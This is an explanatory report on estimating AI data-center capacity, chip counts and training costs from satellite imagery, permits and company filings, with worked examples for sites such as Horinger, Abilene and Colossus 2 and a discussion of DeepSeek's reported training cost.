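| Date when each building opened | Inferred from images | Turning fans, water vapour, parked cars |
| Capacity of each cooling unit | Estimated | Specifications of similar products |
| Share of server racks in use | Assumed | A figure of about 76% for the whole area |
| Type of chip | Assumed | Huawei's products and their availability |

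Turning fans show that a building is shedding some heat, but a building with a tenth of its chips installed would also need some of its fans. Signs of operation are therefore much better evidence of when a building opened than of how many chips it holds. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI applies the reported rack occupancy of the Horinger New Area, the wider development zone, to each of Huawei's buildings. It has no occupancy figure for the buildings themselves. The same method would give about 224 MW and 107,000 H100e if the buildings were full, and 112 MW and 53,000 H100e if they were half full.

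The chip type is also an assumption. In November 2026 Epoch AI revised its estimate from 118,000 Ascend 910C chips to 104,700 of them and 7,700 of the older 910B. This lowered the site's estimated capacity from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e and its estimated power from 184 to 170 MW, although the site itself had not changed.

Chinese officials publish totals that could serve as a check, but these are hard to compare with outside estimates. An article by Lian (2026) on the website of China's statistics bureau gives the computing power of the whole city of Hohhot as more than 125,000 P, 96% of it for AI. One P is 10^15 operations per second, so the total is more than 125 EFLOPS. Epoch AI's August estimate for Horinger alone is 160 EFLOPS at 8 bits. The two figures may still be compatible, because the article appeared in June, before Building 5 opened, and does not specify the precision. If the city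 counts 16-bit operations, its total could be up to twice as high at 8 bits.

### How accurate the estimates are

The specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the cooling model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. But Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and in both the model's estimate was almost exactly right.

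One of the two was a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. An image showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The standard conversions are three gallons a minute per "cooling tower ton" and 4,396 W of heat removed per ton, so the permit figure comes to 211.7 MW. The match confirms the cooling capacity but not how many chips Google had installed.

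For other sites, Epoch AI had a less direct reference, such as a power estimate from a known number of chips. The model's results fell between 77% and 118% of those values. This range probably understates the model's error, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same cases, and the largest error was higher before the adjustment. Epoch AI more cautiously estimates that, in general, a figure for IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For Horinger, that means between 121 and 238 MW. The uncertainty there may be greater, since a site can serve as a reference only if someone has disclosed something about it, and Huawei has disclosed less than most American owners.

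Several weak sources can support one another. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW. Crusoe had reported 103 MW of IT power per building, and multiplying that by 1.4 gives 144 MW of facility power. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer, which is also 103 MW per building. Since Crusoe and Oracle are partners in the project, this match is better evidence for the 103 MW figure than for the cooling model.

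Colossus 2 provided a fairer test, because analysts made their counts from images before SpaceX disclosed the cluster's size. *xAI's Colossus 2*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, counted 119 air-cooled chillers on 22 August 2025 and estimated that they could support about 110,000 GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in September and estimated their capacity at 200 MW. SpaceX later stated in its filing that the first cluster at the site had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW.

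The largest known error came from misidentifying equipment. Epoch AI initially mistook the fans of air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, which remove far more heat with the same size of fan because they evaporate water. The cooling model therefore gave 1.5 GW. This was obviously unrealistic for a building of that size, but an error of 50% would have been much harder to notice. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now lists 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the first result, and no longer includes the cooling model among its sources.

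The analysts sometimes misjudge what a building is for or which chips it holds. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* reported that, according to an industry expert, a tent-like building at Meta Prometheus was not for AI and five others did not hold the chips Epoch AI had assumed. Epoch AI cut the site's planned capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

### Dates and chip types

Estimates of opening dates have been less reliable than estimates of power. Epoch AI expected four buildings at Abilene, with about 600 MW of facility power, to be operating by 1 April 2026. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW of IT power was operational, which meant only two buildings. In an image from March, all four looked complete, but there were fewer cars next to the newer two.

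Epoch AI compared images to estimate an opening date of 1 November for Abilene's last two buildings, which hold a quarter of the site's listed capacity. In March, Building 8 looked the way Building 3 had the previous September, and Epoch AI assumed that Building 8 would also need another seven months. But Epoch AI's timeline now has Building 3 opening in late May, eight months after the September image. The same interval would move Building 8's opening to late November.

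Forecasts have been off by similar amounts. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026 and that Abilene would do so in July. It later estimated that each site took about four months longer than that. Its forecast for Fairwater was closer. It expected the first phase in March. According to SynMax, which sells monitoring of industrial sites, Microsoft started the equipment in April and announced in June that the facility was fully operational.

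Chip type can affect an estimate more than anything visible from above. Epoch AI's large cut to its estimate for Huawei's site at Wuhu came almost entirely from new assumptions about the chips. It had assumed that the site held 100,700 Ascend 910C chips, and now assumes about 172,800 chips of four types, nearly half of them Nvidia's H20. This change raised the estimated number of chips by 72% but lowered the estimated computing capacity by 45%.

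The lower figure may also understate what Wuhu can do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that the H20 has only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but very fast memory, which matters most when a model is answering requests. It argues that an H20 may be better than an H100 at that work, although it counts as only 0.15 H100 equivalents. For China, then, H100 equivalents are a better guide to the size of training run a site could support than to the number of customers it could serve.

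The formula divides by the power of one chip, which causes another problem for Chinese chips. Epoch AI could not find the rated power of some Chinese chips in its earlier work on chip clusters, according to its *Estimation*.

### What images show by themselves

The Federation of American Scientists examined two sites to see how much satellite images could add to public statements. The study is more useful as a check on the companies than as a test of the method, because its author had also worked on Epoch AI's data and so was not fully independent.

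The first site was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the data center company Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before did show disturbed earth inside a marked perimeter. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken on 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and what appeared to be the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the study acknowledges. The company clearly could not meet its original opening date of the third quarter of 2025, and by April it had changed the date for the initial phase to December 2026.

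The second site was xAI's original Colossus in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of two of the site's substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. The image also showed a third substation about as large as the second, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility later confirmed that figure. This estimate required the published capacity of a similar substation as well as the image. An estimate from the site's cooling equipment gave a much wider range, about 200–500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) now lists 340 MW of IT power.

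Photographs were most decisive for counting machines that were outside. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. The company began removing some after residents complained, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The same kind of count can test a claim about capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images indicated only 350 MW of cooling, despite claims that the site had reached a gigawatt.

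Ordinary images cannot show chips, racks or indoor chillers. Analysts can see that a fan is turning, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that they cannot tell its speed. A nearby substation may serve another customer. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. According to the study, images cannot show the chips but are still good enough to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. The results from Omaha and Colossus 2 support the study on power, while the revisions at Wuhu support Heim and Pilz on chips.

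Thermal images could help show whether a finished building is running. In August 2026 SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over Fairwater because a commercial database still listed the halls as under construction, two months after Microsoft had declared them operational. Drones are harder to use abroad because they need access to nearby airspace, which satellites don't. HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects that to be sharp enough to show useful heat patterns from buildings, but its study did not test this.

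### Sites that the method misses

As of December 2026, Epoch AI's list covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with an interval of 30% to 79%. That interval implies that the world total, which Epoch AI derives from its estimates of chip sales, is 1.3 to 3.3 times the capacity on the list.

Some of the missing capacity is probably in sites of less than 100 MW, which attract little press coverage but could be significant in total. Small data centers may also occupy ordinary commercial buildings with no distinctive equipment outside. Even some large buildings are hard to measure. For example, Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans, yet one such data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely and produce more heat.

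The lack of public permits is a bigger problem outside the United States. American local governments differ in what they put online, but in many other countries outsiders can find no permits at all. Images can partly make up for this once construction has started, but they show little about later phases. According to one report, Horinger could eventually have as many as 50 buildings. Epoch AI has not confirmed this, and its own projection adds only one building to those already standing.

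Epoch AI tries to balance its coverage by including smaller sites abroad than in the United States, so the number of sites it lists in each country is a poor guide to how many large clusters that country has.

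## What a cluster costs and what a training run costs

The accuracy of a cost estimate based on a site's power depends on the accuracy of the power estimate, but a bigger problem is that "cost" can mean several things. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4's amortised training cost was $40 million and that the purchase price of its hardware was $800 million.

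### Five figures called "cost"

- **Announced investment** is what a company says it will spend, often over many years and on several sites.
- **Capital cost** is what it takes to build and equip one site.
- **Amortised training cost** is the part of the hardware's cost that one training run uses up, plus energy.
- **Rental price** is what a cloud company would charge for the same number of chip-hours. One chip-hour is one chip running for an hour.
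- **Total development cost** covers the final training run, the experiments and failed attempts that preceded it, and the staff.

Announced investment is the least definite of the five. In autumn 2026, reports of how much Anthropic planned to spend on computing ranged from $518 billion to $807 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters took the lower figure from a confidential draft of Anthropic's S-1, and MarketWatch reached the higher one by combining arrangements with different terms. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gave a third total. Anthropic left its own total blank in the version of the S-1 it made public on 26 October.

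Much of the range comes from differences between the contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists nine contracts, some with a guaranteed minimum, some with only an upper limit and some with only an estimate. One of the largest is with SpaceXAI, for "up to" $120.5 billion into 2029. But Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, so it has committed to only a fraction of that sum.

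Most of these commitments are also payments to use chips that other companies own. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion, and part of that money pays for data centers that Amazon counts as its own investment. Adding Anthropic's commitment to Amazon's investment would count the same machines twice.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. Each chip needs 2,088 W of IT power, as worked out earlier, so the cluster needs about 209 MW.

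Epoch AI estimates capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction. At that rate, the site costs $7.9 billion, including $5.4 billion for servers and networking, or about $54,300 per chip.

To find the amortised cost, an analyst has to decide how quickly the hardware loses value. The simplest assumption is that it loses value evenly over a fixed life. With a four-year life, a 90-day run uses up about 6.2% of the hardware's original value, or $335 million.

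Cottier and colleagues instead assumed that hardware loses value as newer chips offer more performance per dollar. That improvement runs at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip bought a year before training starts is worth about 72% of its original price. They then calculated:

amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.32

In the formula, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. For new chips at $54,300 each, the formula gives $432 million.

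Electricity adds little to the cost. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71% of capacity, and a further 14% for cooling and other overheads. On those assumptions, the 90-day run uses about $30 million of electricity.

The rental price varies by customer. The cloud company Nebius raised its price for a B200 chip to $8.50 an hour, effective 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). At that price, 216 million chip-hours cost $1.84 billion.

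| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost of the site | 0.209 GW × $38 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Capital cost of the computing hardware alone | 0.209 GW × $26 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Amortised training cost, even loss of value over four years | $335 million + $30 million of energy | $365 million |
| Amortised training cost, depreciation as in Cottier and colleagues | $432 million + $30 million of energy | $462 million |
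| Rental price at Nebius's public rate | 216 million × $8.50 | $1.84 billion |

The highest figure in the table is more than 20 times the lowest, although all of them describe the same chips.

The rental figure is probably too high for a customer of this size. At $8.50 an hour, the rent would pay for the entire site in about 13 months, so a customer who needed 100,000 chips would have good reason to negotiate a long contract or build its own site. Public rates can be well above what customers pay, as prices for the older H100 show. Nebius now charges $4.50 an hour for an H100. In mid-October, the median advertised price was $3.53 and an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If B200 transactions were as far below Nebius's rate, the rent in the example would be about $1.1 billion.

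Rents also change much faster than the cost of hardware a company already owns. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that B200 rents had risen 120% since January 2026 and H100 rents 35%. Renting B200s for the same run would therefore have cost less than half as much at the start of the year.

The rise casts doubt on the amortised figures too. Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for every chip it tracked were 9% to 143% higher than they would be if the chip lost value evenly over six years. If chips hold their value that well, a training run uses up less of their value than either method suggests, but nobody knows how long that will last. Cost estimates also depend heavily on the assumed lifespan. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site, including capital, at about $8.5 billion. That rises to $13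 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

### Where the $38 billion comes from

Epoch AI models the cost of a typical American data center that is owned and run by a very large cloud company and filled with Nvidia GB200 servers. The server prices come from SemiAnalysis's public estimates, and the construction costs come from an index for major American markets, with 7–10% added for liquid cooling. Epoch AI calls this a stylised model, not an estimate for any particular facility.

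Nevertheless, it applies the same $38 billion per gigawatt to every site on its list, regardless of chip type, country or opening date. It gives two reasons: computing hardware makes up about two thirds of the capital cost, and the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat over time. Using a single figure is reasonable for comparing American sites that use Nvidia chips, but much less so for sites with chips from Google, Amazon or Huawei.

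Even in the United States, real sites differ from Epoch AI's cost model, which assumes that all the power comes from the grid. Epoch AI notes that an on-site power plant would probably raise the cost. Colossus 2 gets power from a plant with dozens of gas turbines, so the estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt is probably less than SpaceXAI and its suppliers spent there.

Epoch AI used a rate of $44 billion per gigawatt in November 2025, and almost all of the difference from the $38 billion rate is a change of unit. The earlier rate was per gigawatt of server power, while the $38 billion rate is per gigawatt of IT power, which also covers switches and other computing equipment. Dividing $44 billion by the 1.14 overhead for that equipment gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's typical figure per gigawatt of facility power was about $30 billion both times. Multiplying a site's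 facility power by the $38 billion rate would overstate its cost by 20–40%.

A second estimate is roughly in line with the first. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an analysis by the brokerage Bernstein, in which chip foundries receive $1.1 billion per gigawatt, or 2.5–3% of the capital cost of a data center with GB200 servers. Those percentages imply a total of $37–44 billion per gigawatt. The agreement gives some support to cost estimates for American sites with Nvidia hardware, which both analyses describe, but it isn't evidence about the cost of Chinese sites.

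### Horinger's $6.4 billion

Epoch AI lists the capital cost of Huawei's Horinger site as $6.4 billion and estimates its IT power at 0.17 GW. At $38 billion per GW, a site of that size would cost $6.46 billion, which matches the listed cost apart from rounding. The same rate gives the listed cost at every other stage of the site's timeline: $1.6 billion at 42 MW, $3.3 billion at 87 MW, $8.2 billion at 216 MW and a projected $13.3 billion at 351 MW. The rate is unchanged at the last stage, even though that stage includes a building for Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips.

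The $6.4 billion figure is therefore the power estimate converted to dollars. It includes no independent evidence of what Huawei's chips cost, what the builders charged or what Huawei spent. By the same formula, November's cut in the power estimate from 184 to 170 MW would have lowered the cost estimate by about $500 million, without any new information about prices.

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America* provides separate evidence on Chinese prices. It puts Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend chips, at about $8 million. Epoch AI's estimate of 104,700 Ascend 910C chips at Horinger would fill about 273 of these systems, which would cost $2.2 billion, compared with $4.4 billion at the rate of $26 billion per gigawatt for computing hardware. ChinaTalk also estimates that a 400 MW data center costs about $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the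 United States. Scaled to 170 MW, the Chinese figure is about $1 billion, half of what Epoch AI's rate implies.

Together these come to about $3.2 billion, or half the listed cost. This check is rough because it leaves out the site's 7,700 older chips, assumes that Huawei installed the other chips in CloudMatrix systems, and uses a price for customers, which Huawei does not pay. But it shows that the listed cost could easily be wrong by a factor of two even if the power estimate is exactly right.

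The fixed rate can also distort comparisons between countries. It implies a capital cost of about $47 billion for Colossus 2, or $32,000 per H100e, and $79,000 per H100e for Horinger, in China. Horinger's figure is two and a half times as high only because its chips use more power per H100e, since the rate assumes the same price per watt at both sites. With the $3.2 billion figure, Horinger's capacity costs about $40,000 per H100e, and most of the difference disappears.

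### When the owner does not pay the market price

Companies that make their own chips, such as Google, Amazon and Huawei, do not buy them at a market price. To estimate the cost of Google's TPUs, Cottier and colleagues took the geometric mean of a low figure, based on the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia H100, and a high figure, based on the prices of comparable Nvidia chips. The low figure leaves out Google's research costs and its payments to Broadcom, which helps design the chips, while the high figure includes Nvidia's profit. Google's accountants need to know what the company spent, but anyone judging whether a rival could afford the same cluster needs the market price.

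The prices companies charge each other can be just as hard to interpret. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) describes how Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. A supplier that owns part of its customer may accept a price it would not offer others.

Adding up only the hardware a developer owns will miss most of the hardware it uses, because leases move costs from one set of accounts to another. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $161.2 billion in rent, before interest, for five-year leases on TPU equipment from Broadcom. It reports minimum purchase commitments of about $265.6 billion as of the end of June 2026, but that total excludes equipment leases. Before the prospectus came out, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that would not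 appear on Anthropic's balance sheet.

Governments lower some of the owner's costs through tax breaks and subsidies. Epoch AI sets sales tax to zero in its American model because most states exempt data center equipment. It also estimates the effect of property-tax reductions, but warns that many of the agreements are incomplete or hard to compare. These reductions shift part of the cost to taxpayers but don't make the site cheaper to build.

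The effect of a subsidy depends mainly on what it pays for. In the worked example, electricity accounts for $30 million of an amortised cost of $365–462 million. A government that paid half the electricity bill would reduce the cost of the run by only 3–4%, while paying for half the chips would reduce it by nearly half. Cheap power in Inner Mongolia is therefore a poor explanation for any large difference in training costs between China and the United States.

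Rental prices are one of the few market signals from inside China. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* gives a top rate of 14.76 yuan per H100-hour, or roughly $2. But for many Chinese training runs, outsiders don't know which chip was used. The delivery company Meituan disclosed that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the run took about 1.7 million chip-days and infers from a remark about memory that the chips were similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B. That is about 41 million chip-hours, but calculating the run's cost would also require an hourly price for the chips, which the estimate does not provide.

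### The 2024 study and later estimates

Cottier and colleagues made the most detailed public estimate of training costs. They selected models that were among the ten most computation-heavy at release, then looked up or estimated the chips, hours and prices for each. The original summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models*, covered 45 models, and a revised version of the paper covers 41. In both versions, the amortised cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9 in the revised version.

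The growth rate is more reliable than the cost of any one model. Calculating costs from rental prices gave almost the same growth rate, 2.5-fold a year, but the costs were about twice as high on average. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs, whose prices were estimates, raised the growth rate to about threefold a year. GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the study at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Neither figure includes the cost of the building or of buying training data.

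Cottier and colleagues also estimated the total development cost of GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and two earlier models. They assumed that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, took 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run. Including this additional computation raised the estimate of GPT-4's amortised hardware cost from about $40 million to $90 million. Staff made up 29–49% of the total cost if their shares in the company were counted, and 19–33% if not. These percentages are rough because the researchers had to guess how much each person had worked from lists of contributors, which named 284 people for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini.

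The final run may now be an even smaller part of the whole. Cunningham suggests that it can be one fifth or less of the computation in a development programme, so an outsider who knows only the cost of the final run could greatly underestimate the cost of the model.

Cottier and colleagues expected the largest training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, but published estimates have not reached that level. In July 2026, the writer Dror Poleg, who charts the costliest run in Epoch AI's database of models, put the record at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, or hundreds of millions of dollars. If costs had grown 2.4-fold a year, the record would have been 18 times the cost of GPT-4 by then.

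It is hard to tell whether costs have really grown more slowly. Epoch AI can estimate costs for only some models, and developers now publish less about the largest ones, so the costliest run may be missing from the database. The hardware for a billion-dollar run exists. At the prices in the worked example, such a run would use about 220,000 B200s for 90 days, and Stargate Abilene has the computing capacity of about 400,000. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. Forecasters therefore have to distinguish between the costliest run and the costliest run with a published estimate.

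### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model with a technical report that put the training cost at $5.576 million. Many readers compared this with the billions that American companies were spending on data centers and concluded that DeepSeek had done the same work for a tiny fraction of the price.

The figure was the rental price of the final training run only, including a small amount of work after the main phase. DeepSeek reported that the run used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and multiplied that by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded staff, data and the purchase of the 2,048-chip cluster.

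Critics objected mainly to what the figure omitted. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei argued that DeepSeek's total spending as a company was not vastly different from that of American developers. He also offered a fairer comparison for V3's training cost, the few tens of millions of dollars that Anthropic spent to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 cost less than that, but nowhere near a thousand times less.

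Defenders pointed out that DeepSeek had never claimed to report its total costs. The analyst Ben Thompson, in *DeepSeek FAQ* (2025), also argued that the reported chip-hours were enough to train such a model. The formula from the first section supports him. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 2.664 million chip-hours of the main phase could have supplied that with the chips running at about 17% of their peak 8-bit speed, a modest utilisation. Because DeepSeek published the model, outsiders can check the number of parameters, but they have to trust the company on the number of tokens.

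The critics and defenders were mostly discussing different costs, so both can be right. The $5.6 million is a plausible rental price for one run, and it would rise to only $7.6 million at the October 2026 H100 rental rate of $2.74 an hour. The $1.6 billion is the capital cost of hardware that DeepSeek could use for many runs, for experiments and for serving users. A fair comparison with GPT-4 would use GPT-4's rental price or its amortised cost of $40 million, not the $800 million purchase price of its hardware.

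### What company accounts reveal

Prospectuses and annual accounts are the best evidence of total spending, because auditors check the accounts and companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Anthropic's S-1 shows that it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion.

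The S-1 also shows that serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. But Anthropic manages its computing power as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides that power among training, research and serving, so the filing gives no cost for any one model.

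Outsiders cannot work out the cost of a site from Anthropic's disclosures. Anthropic names its suppliers and discloses the value of many contracts but, according to Tom's Hardware, gives no breakdown by chip type or gigawatts. Without the number of chips or a power figure, outsiders cannot calculate a price per chip from a $110 billion contract.

The other party's filings can also reveal details of a contract. Details of a deal between Anthropic and xAI, reportedly worth $1.25 billion a month, first appeared in SpaceX's filing, months before Anthropic published its own. OpenAI has not yet made a prospectus public, so the main source for its costs is a set of audited 2025 accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the accounts show costs of $34 billion, close to half of it paid to Microsoft. These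 payments cover far more than any single training run.

The large cloud companies publish even broader totals. Epoch AI used their accounts to show that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. These totals combine spending on AI data centers and ordinary ones across many countries.

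A company's total spending on computing can still rule out some claims about the cost of a training run. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $6.57 billion on computing for everything except serving paying customers. No training run could have cost the company more than that over those six months, and the true maximum must be lower because the money also paid for experiments, free users and internal work.

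## What a cluster is used for

When a company completes a very large cluster, people often conclude that it has trained a very large model there. This assumes that the chips work together as one cluster, that one customer has all of them, that they are training a model rather than serving users or running experiments, and that the work goes into a single model. Each assumption is false for some well-known company or site, and where any is false, the largest run was smaller than the cluster's size suggests.

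### From a cluster to a model

In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips and said it would use them to train leading models. But the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used only 32,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for that run is 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The full cluster could have done that much computation in about 20 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation.

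Large sites also often have several customers. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 chips, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX then agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month, and signed a smaller deal with the start-up Reflection AI. The two Memphis sites had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's deal left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million of that, and Google's chips would reduce that by about 280,000.

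Outsiders know about these customers partly because SpaceX now has to report to shareholders. Other suppliers keep their customers' names secret. CoreWeave attributes 72% of its 2025 revenue to "Customer A", which Epoch AI is almost certain is Microsoft. But Microsoft may not be the user, since it supplies computing power to OpenAI. Nvidia has reported that a meaningful amount of its revenue came indirectly from "one AI research and deployment company", a phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself. At least one industry analyst says Anthropic uses Amazon's site in Mississippi, which has about 200,000 H100e, but it is unclear whether Anthropic is the only user. Epoch AI does not name a user for Horinger or Nusajaya, and whoever rents those chips could be in another country.

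A signed contract does not prove that the customer is using the chips yet. Meta agreed in 2025 to pay CoreWeave an average of $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 show only two customers who each provided more than 10% of its $2 billion in revenue, and Epoch AI identifies them as Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta therefore paid at most about $200 million that quarter, or $800 million a year, which is about a third of the contract's average.

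Even a developer with a whole cluster to itself needs much of it for other work. OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D) in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic seems to have put a larger share into R&D. It reportedly spent $4.1 billion of its $6.8 billion computing bill that year on training its models.

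AI companies spend most of their R&D computing budgets on work other than the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' R&D computing bills with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models they released about three months later. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese developers, they accounted for 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai) and 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax). The rest paid for experiments, models the companies never released, and the generation of training data.

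MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three. About 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu point out that they measured spending, not operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

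A developer can also train several models at once. Elon Musk said Colossus 2 was training seven models in April, according to alby13 (2026), a personal blog and so a weak source. The largest reportedly needed about two months of pre-training, the main phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Colossus 2 had roughly 556,000 H100e at the time. If one model had used the whole site for 60 days at 30% utilisation, its training would have taken 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP. If seven models had shared the site equally over that period, each would have received 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

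### What capacity can rule out

Although capacity is poor evidence that a large run took place, it can show that one was impossible. The formula from the first section, rearranged, gives the time a site would need for a run of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the largest run with a public estimate:

days = 10^27 / (H100e × 1.979 × 10^15 × utilisation × 86,400)

Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% utilisation. At 30%, with every chip working on the same run in 8-bit arithmetic, the results are:

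| Site | H100e | Days to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 13 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 19 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 | 33 |
| VNET Ulanqab, China | 123,000 | 160 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 240 |
| Sines, Portugal | 32,000 | 610 |

Colossus 2 would have needed 17.5 days with the 1,112,000 H100e that Epoch AI listed earlier in the autumn. All these times would double for chips that run at half speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

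Economics also limits how long a run should last. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a company that starts earlier gets more training time but uses less efficient technology. Epoch AI estimates that better methods make training about 3 times as efficient each year and that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year. If both rates are constant, the best length for a run is 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty about the rates widens this to a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. A 240-day run at Horinger, just under eight months, would be within the limit, but a 16-bit run of 480 days would exceed it, as would any run of 10^27 FLOP at Sines.

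However, Horinger has not been at its present size for 240 days. The fans on its newest operating building were turning by 18 August 2026. To reach 10^27 FLOP between then and 30 November, the whole site would have needed an implausibly high utilisation of 69%. But a run that began on 12 May, when the site had 41,000 H100e, would have needed only 47%. An outsider therefore needs the site's history as well as its current size to rule out a claim. An error of a factor of 1.4 in the size could change the conclusion.

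Ruling out a training run by a company is harder than ruling one out at a single site, because a run can be split across sites. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written in late 2025, describes splitting a run as possible but less efficient. At the time, people in the industry thought Colossus was the only site large enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP. An outsider would have to add up all the computing capacity a company owns or rents, including any abroad, before ruling out such a run.

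None of these limits can confirm that a run took place. Colossus 2 could perform nearly seven runs of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, but that isn't evidence that SpaceXAI has completed any.

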